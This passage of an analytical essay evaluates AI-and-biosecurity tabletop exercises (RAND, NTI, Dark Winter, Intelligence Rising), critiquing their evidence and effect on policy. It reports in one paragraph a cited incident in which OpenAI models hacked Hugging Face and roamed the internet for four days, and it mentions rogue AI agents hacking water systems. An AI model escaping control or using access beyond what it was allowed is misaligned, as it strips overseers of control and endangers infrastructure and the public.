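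Viral Uplift's players wanted the surveillance that made this possible. But the data helped because officials had agreed beforehand what to look for. Without that agreement, better surveillance might only have given them more alarming reports to argue about. The European officials wanted agreed thresholds, which would meet the same need for agreement in advance.

Panjabi proposes three warning signs for AI and biology, each paired with a response. For example, an order to a supplier for a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence should lead to watermarks and tracing for biological design tools. This pairing is looser than the one in his own story. A supplier might need the watermark to recognise that AI had produced the sequence, in which case the response would have to come before the warning sign. A tabletop exercise could quickly catch problems like this. Players would receive a supplier's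 report of an ambiguous order and have to say whether it counted as a warning sign, who would decide and what that person could legally do.

Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for Robot Insurgency. RAND could rerun the exercise with players able to attribute the attack quickly, or with the same attack on better-protected infrastructure, to see whether the addition helped. It could also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. RAND does not appear to have published such a rerun since proposing the idea in October 2025.

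A rerun would need a realistic version of the new capability. Suppose players think there is a 20% chance that China launched the attack, and they receive a tool that is right 90% of the time, whether or not China was responsible. In 100 such crises, China would be responsible for 20, and the tool would correctly identify it in 18 of them. It would also wrongly identify China in eight of the other 80. When the tool identifies China, there is still a 31% chance (8 out of 26) that China is innocent. A committee that had asked for rapid attribution might still be unable to decide after receiving it. If the designers told players that the tool was right, the rerun would make the capability look much more valuable than it is.

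CSIS also wants Congress to test a bill's provisions against an AI opponent while members are still drafting it. For a programme of cybersecurity grants, players could run the same attack with and without the extra defences the grants would pay for. The result would depend on how much protection the designers assumed a dollar would buy, but they would have to state that assumption, and critics could change it and play again.

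### Effects on policy

The clearest published example of an AI exercise leading to a government document comes from CISA, which planned its June 2024 session partly to inform a playbook for AI security incidents. CISA held a second exercise that September and published the playbook in January 2025, slightly later than intended. The playbook explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems, but provides no new powers or money. It grew out of the practical question participants had worked on, which was whom to tell and how.

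The reports on the RAND and NTI exercises are harder to connect to any decision. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Severance and colleagues identify a law, budget or plan that changed as a result, and they published too soon after the sessions for such a change to be likely. The bills that CSIS recommends aren't good evidence of influence either, because lawmakers had introduced one of them in June 2026, a month before the exercise.

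Real incidents have been more visible than exercises in the public debate. In August 2026, Representative Ted Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, which cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to argue for a switch to stop dangerous AI systems. In one of them, OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and roamed the internet for four days. RAND's players had wanted something close to such a switch the year before, but they were responding to a fictional scenario.

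Biosecurity policy has moved more slowly. Panjabi reports that President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord in October 2026 that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. The accord largely lets the companies decide how to design those safeguards and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi also notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening DNA orders had not advanced since January.

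Exercises may also help in ways that nobody can trace. Several of RAND's players were serving officials who make policy for their agencies. An official who has struggled in an exercise to decide whether to blame China may ask better questions the next time a strange cyberattack occurs.

Every Robot Insurgency group wanted a channel to China, and people were still calling for something like it in November 2026. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes Representative James Walkinshaw, who argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. RAND's players had reasoned in much the same way about 18 months earlier, when they hoped China would help them lock down the world's networks.

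## How much an exercise can prove

Severance and colleagues begin their findings from Munich with a claim about the world, before any about policy. They report that the fictional pandemic is a "plausible, high-consequence bioterror scenario" that technical experts and counterterrorism professionals think deserves action soon. On its website, NTI calls the plausibility of the threat the key takeaway. Euronews (2025) then reported that, according to the 14 experts, the scenario was "entirely plausible in the coming years".

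The experts' agreement is weak evidence that the scenario is plausible, because NTI wrote the scenario, invited the players and summarised what they said. People who accept an invitation to discuss engineered pandemics also tend to worry about them already, so they would probably have called the scenario plausible even if it weren't. For example, if a group like this one would call the scenario plausible 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, a reader who started at 50% should move to about 54%.

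"Plausible" is also a vague word. One player might put the chance of such an attack this decade at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, and both could agree with the finding. NTI published no estimates, and the players had no second scenario to compare this one with. A production company also made news videos for the session and helped shape the story, which added the kind of detail that misled the forecasters in the 1983 experiment.

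Michaels's *Politically unthinkable* makes a related complaint about nuclear war scenarios, which describe what happens when somebody uses the weapons without addressing the attacker's political purpose. KILL-9's motive takes up only a few lines of NTI's report. A player could find every technical step credible without considering how often people with that much money and training want to kill nearly everyone.

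### The people in the room

RAND repeats its scenarios, which helps, but less than you might expect from the number of players. People in a meeting respond to one another, so 13 players in one conversation are closer to one observation than to 13. The groups also differed. In Robot Insurgency, one consisted of officials and another mostly of junior analysts. Even a point that came up in all four runs may not come up in every group. If only half of all possible groups would raise it, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four did.

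The person running the session can also influence the result. One example is Dark Winter, a two-day smallpox exercise at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington in June 2001. According to the script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), its designers played the officials who advised the players. Tara O'Toole played the deputy health secretary and presented three ways to distribute the vaccine, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Her colleague Thomas Inglesby gave the briefing on smallpox. Both then helped write the main account of the lessons, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby's *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002).

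The same people invented the crisis, explained it to the players, offered them choices and decided what the results meant. This is common, since few outsiders know an exercise well enough to write about it, and RAND's analysts also write up their own sessions. But an organiser who expects players to discover a vaccine shortage will probably notice every remark about vaccines. Readers can't check for this bias unless the organisers publish their notes or let a second team sort them.

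None of the three pandemic exercises had a published comparison group either. RAND's players wanted better disease surveillance, but they might have said so without playing. Nobody can tell what the session added without also asking the players beforehand or asking similar people who didn't play.

Some of the funders have a stake in the subject. Severance and colleagues say NTI's exercise would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded research on catastrophic risks and also supported RAND's work on Robot Insurgency. FP Analytics says its 2024 simulation built on a roundtable it had hosted with CEPI, its sponsor. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* describes an exercise that CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center held in June 2026 about CEPI's own 100 Days Mission.

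No published evidence suggests that any of these funders changed a finding. They are more likely to influence the exercises earlier, when they choose which scenarios to fund. A foundation that thought engineered pandemics were far-fetched wouldn't fund an exercise about one, so the growing number of such exercises is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

### Dark Winter and the number ten

In Dark Winter, 12 current and former senior officials played the National Security Council, with Sam Nunn, a former senator who had co-founded NTI that year, as president. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in shopping malls in three cities and infected 3,000 people. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), it ended 13 days after officials learned of the outbreak, with 16,000 cases, 1,000 deaths and no vaccine left.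 Health advisers told the players that, at worst, there could be 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. If 3,000 people have the virus and it spreads at that rate for three more rounds, there are about 3.3 million cases in total. At three new infections per patient there are 120,000 cases, and at two there are 45,000. The size of the worst case therefore depended mostly on the assumed number of infections per patient, which many scientists thought was too high.

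In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) described a model they built at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They assumed that each patient would infect three others, and said that even this was above most historical averages. Gani and Leach estimated four to six, according to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12 more*, which summarises their paper. In *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War.

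| Source | People infected by each patient |
|---|---|
| Briefing given to Dark Winter's players | 13–20 "historically" |
| Dark Winter's scenario | 10 |
| Gani and Leach | 4–6 |
| Meltzer and colleagues | Historical averages well below 3 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Median of 2 in the first round, range 0–38 |

The choice of ten had some basis in past outbreaks. Bhatnagar and colleagues found a median of 12 in outbreaks that spread mostly inside hospitals, and 15 if doctors had failed to recognise the first patient's disease. But in outbreaks that stayed in the community, the median was one. Once doctors recognise smallpox, they can isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. Dark Winter's worst case depended on the rate staying at ten long after the whole country knew about the attack. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific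 American's *Uncertain Threat* that it was "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

The historical figures may be too low for a modern attack, though. Many people in those outbreaks had some protection from vaccination, while an estimated 80% of Americans had none by 2001, according to the briefing. Gani and Leach thought estimates of around two had neglected this immunity. A rate of five, the middle of their range, would give about 470,000 cases after the same three rounds. That would still be a national disaster, but a seventh of the figure the designers' rate produces.

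Barrett also criticises the designers for relying heavily on Yugoslavia's 1972 smallpox epidemic while largely ignoring two things that had made it worse, Kosovo's poor public health services and the social exclusion of its Albanians. A rate of spread depends on the place as well as the virus, so the designers could not simply apply Yugoslavia's figure to Oklahoma.

Some of the lessons don't depend on the disputed number. Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself and told the president that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". He would presumably have objected just as strongly with 45,000 cases. The vaccine shortage is a less clear case. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that stopping an outbreak that began with 100 infections would take about 9 million doses, or as many as 29 million if things went badly. Dark Winter's players had 12 million,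 so the stockpile could have been too small even under milder assumptions, though not in every attack.

Dark Winter's designers wrote in April 2002 that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors". By then, the exercise had already reached the White House. According to Pitt Med, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes soon after 11 September and asked for a briefing. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times. The government then planned to offer smallpox vaccination to 10.5 million people, which Scientific American says was partly based on mock scenarios and models. Lane wanted to start with about 40,000 emergency workers and vaccinate others only if they came into contact with a patient.

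### Finding gaps and predicting events

Organisers usually answer such criticism by saying that they are looking for gaps. NTI gave this as the purpose of its 2022 exercise, and Nunn told Congress in 2001, "You often don't know what you don't know until you've been tested." RAND's Girven similarly distinguishes preparedness from prediction. On its *Dark Winter* page, the Center for Health Security now calls the exercise a teaching resource and warns that the inputs to its model were fictional.

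Defending exercises as a search for gaps works for some findings. If a health minister believes that everyone knows who can order a quarantine, one session in which two officials both claim the power is enough to prove the minister wrong. But no number of sessions can establish how likely the attack is, so organisers who use this defence should not also present the plausibility of the threat as their main result. Teaching officials can also be hard to separate from persuading them. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool from advocates who needed to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood was nearly impossible to assess.

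People can mistake a scenario for a forecast, as some did with NTI's exercise of March 2021. NTI and the Munich Security Conference gave 19 leaders a scenario in which terrorists release an engineered strain of monkeypox in May 2022. A real monkeypox outbreak spread around the world that month. St Vincent Times' *Monkeypox Was a Table-Top Simulation in March 2021* was one of many retellings, and an anonymous website, *Tabletop Exercise*, labels the exercise "predictive". Some people concluded that the organisers had known about the outbreak in advance or had planned it.

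The coincidence has an ordinary explanation. Monkeypox was a sensible virus to choose because it had been spreading in Nigeria since 2017 and travellers had carried it to several other countries. Designers also usually set their crises a year or two ahead. With enough exercises about known diseases, some will match later events. This one matched only the name of the virus and the month. In the scenario 271 million people die, while the real outbreak had killed about 140 by the time the World Health Organization ended its emergency in May 2023.

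NTI's fictional outbreak in Ankovia was set to begin in July 2026, and that month passed without an engineered pandemic. This does not count against the exercise, because NTI never said the outbreak would happen then.

Two government exercises are better evidence for the organisers' defence. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic in Britain. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capability were insufficient, with social care among the weak points. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, a new influenza virus arrives from China and kills 586,000 Americans. A draft report from October 2019 described confusion about which agency was in charge and too little capacity to make protective equipment and ventilators.

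The gaps remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. Most of Cygnus's 22 recommendations were also unfinished, and the British government did not publish the report until 2020. The organisers of both exercises had chosen the wrong virus but correctly identified several of the shortages.

The choice of influenza still mattered, because British planners assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Cygnus was therefore mainly about coping with mass illness and death, and officials got little practice with the decisions that dominated 2020, such as when to order a lockdown or how to test and trace millions of people. The warnings that came true can also seem more impressive than they are, since a long list of recommendations will nearly always include some that look wise after a later disaster. A fair score would also count the listed gaps that turned out not to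 matter.

### What 43 games about an AI race can establish

The most detailed study of repeated AI exercises, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. In this strategy game, teams play rival governments and technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and decides how to spend its research effort, sometimes in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, and the teams, unlike RAND's players, have to deal with the results of their choices.

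They identified 12 recurring patterns in the games. Companies usually raced each other, and often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI at about the same time, and the losing side then often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. Teams stole models or research secrets in nearly every game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors, which was hard to achieve and usually happened only when governments imposed it.

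It is not surprising that the teams raced, because the designers built the game around a race and gave each team its own conditions for winning. The near-simultaneous finishes are more interesting because nothing in the published rules requires them. But a facilitator's rulings affect how fast each team advances and how safe its AI is.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mostly on memory and some reports to clients. Each facilitator first wrote a list of answers alone, and then a fourth author, who had not run any games, led a discussion to combine them.

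The players were also unusual. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five conference games were among effective altruists, a community unusually concerned about AI risk. These players know the subject, which makes their moves more realistic in some ways, but many have read the same arguments about AI races and may play the way those arguments predict.

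For these reasons, the study is closer to the considered opinion of three experienced people than to 43 separate tests. The facilitators say running the games made them more worried about a military conflict over AI. They may have learned something true about rivalry, but their worry may also come from four years of watching fictional conflicts whose outcomes they partly decided.

### Weapons already in use

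Even an exercise with no faults takes up officials' time. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that extreme hypotheticals are drawing attention away from threats that already exist. Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years and Mauroni on military defence against chemical and biological weapons for 40. They point out that AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops.

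Arnold and Mauroni say the United States has been losing the people who could put such scenarios in perspective. Congress ended an annual report on countering weapons proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on reducing these threats in 2019, and a series of conferences for specialists stopped after 2023. They say experts from other fields then offered untested scenarios, as they had after 11 September, and leaders remained unprepared for real events such as Syria's use of chemical weapons. Arnold and Mauroni accept that the concerns about AI may be valid, but they object to basing defence policy on hypotheticals whose main assumptions nobody has tested.

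Arnold and Mauroni make a convincing case that expertise has declined, but a weaker one that scenarios caused the decline. Congress and the Pentagon made the cuts of 2013 and 2019 before AI-designed viruses were a prominent worry. Arnold and Mauroni also don't measure how much money or staff time has moved from chemical weapons to AI. Defense One reports that US Army leaders are overhauling their approach to biological threats with AI at the centre, but this could either add to the older work or replace it.

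The obvious reply is that rare catastrophes leave no record to learn from. Suppose that AI had created a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic every year since the start of 2023. There would still have been an 81% chance of seeing none by the end of 2026, so four years without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Chloropicrin has the longer record, but it cannot spread from person to person, and planners have to consider how bad an event would be as well as how often it has happened. Mauroni himself has warned against relying too much on the past. *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* (Mauroni and Cross, 2025) opens with the question of whether the Pentagon is still preparing for biological warfare "as if it's 1970".

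On its own, that reply would protect any scenario from criticism, since an invented disaster has no record either. The better scenarios have evidence for their parts. Researchers can't count AI-enabled pandemics, but they can test whether novices complete laboratory tasks with a chatbot, and companies can look for weapons-related work among their users. Arnold and Mauroni similarly call for stress tests of each major assumption. They also want AI companies to help pay for a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving violent nonstate groups, which lost its government funding in 2024. The database would be cheap to fund, and designers could use it to make their fictional attackers resemble real ones.

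### Changing one assumption at a time

Organisers could learn much more from the same number of sessions by comparing what players decide under different circumstances. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention this kind of exercise, called an "alternative conditions" game. RAND's proposed reruns of Robot Insurgency would be a step towards this, but the comparison works best if organisers plan it before the first session and randomly assign groups to each version.

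RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times. It could have told five groups that terrorists made the virus and the other five that it escaped from a state laboratory, keeping everything else the same. Suppose five of the ten groups then favoured restrictions on AI models. If they were exactly the five told about terrorists, the designers could be fairly confident that the virus's origin made the difference, because chance would produce that split only once in 252 tries. If four had been told about terrorists and one about the laboratory, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten. Ten sessions are enough to detect a big effect but would miss a modest one.

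Designers could also start every session with the same briefing but vary the cause of the events it describes. In some sessions the strange outbreak would turn out to be natural, or the cyberattack would be the work of ordinary criminals. Players who know the exercise is about AI may blame AI too readily, and varying the cause would show how often they do. It would also give them practice at changing their minds.

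Organisers would need a different test for a scenario's plausibility. Each player could privately write down the chance of such an attack in the next ten years, both before and after the session. The organisers could ask the same question about a second scenario they considered far-fetched. If players rated both about equally likely, their approval of the first would be very weak evidence that it was plausible. It would also help to invite a few specialists who have argued in print that the danger is exaggerated, especially if the organisers published their objections.

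Some of the remaining problems are easy to fix. The organisers could choose their main question before the first run, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial. Somebody who did not design the exercise could run it, and two analysts could sort the notes separately and publish their disagreements. Facilitators could fill in a record form on the day of each session, so that games would not have to be reconstructed from memory, as more than half were.

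All this would make exercises more rigid, and officials who came for a free discussion might enjoy them less. An organisation that only wants to teach ministers about an unfamiliar danger can reasonably skip most of it. But every organiser who claims to have found a gap could name the office responsible for closing it and check its progress a year later. In Britain, a check in October 2017, a year after Exercise Cygnus, would have left more than two years to work on the exercise's recommendations before COVID-19 arrived.
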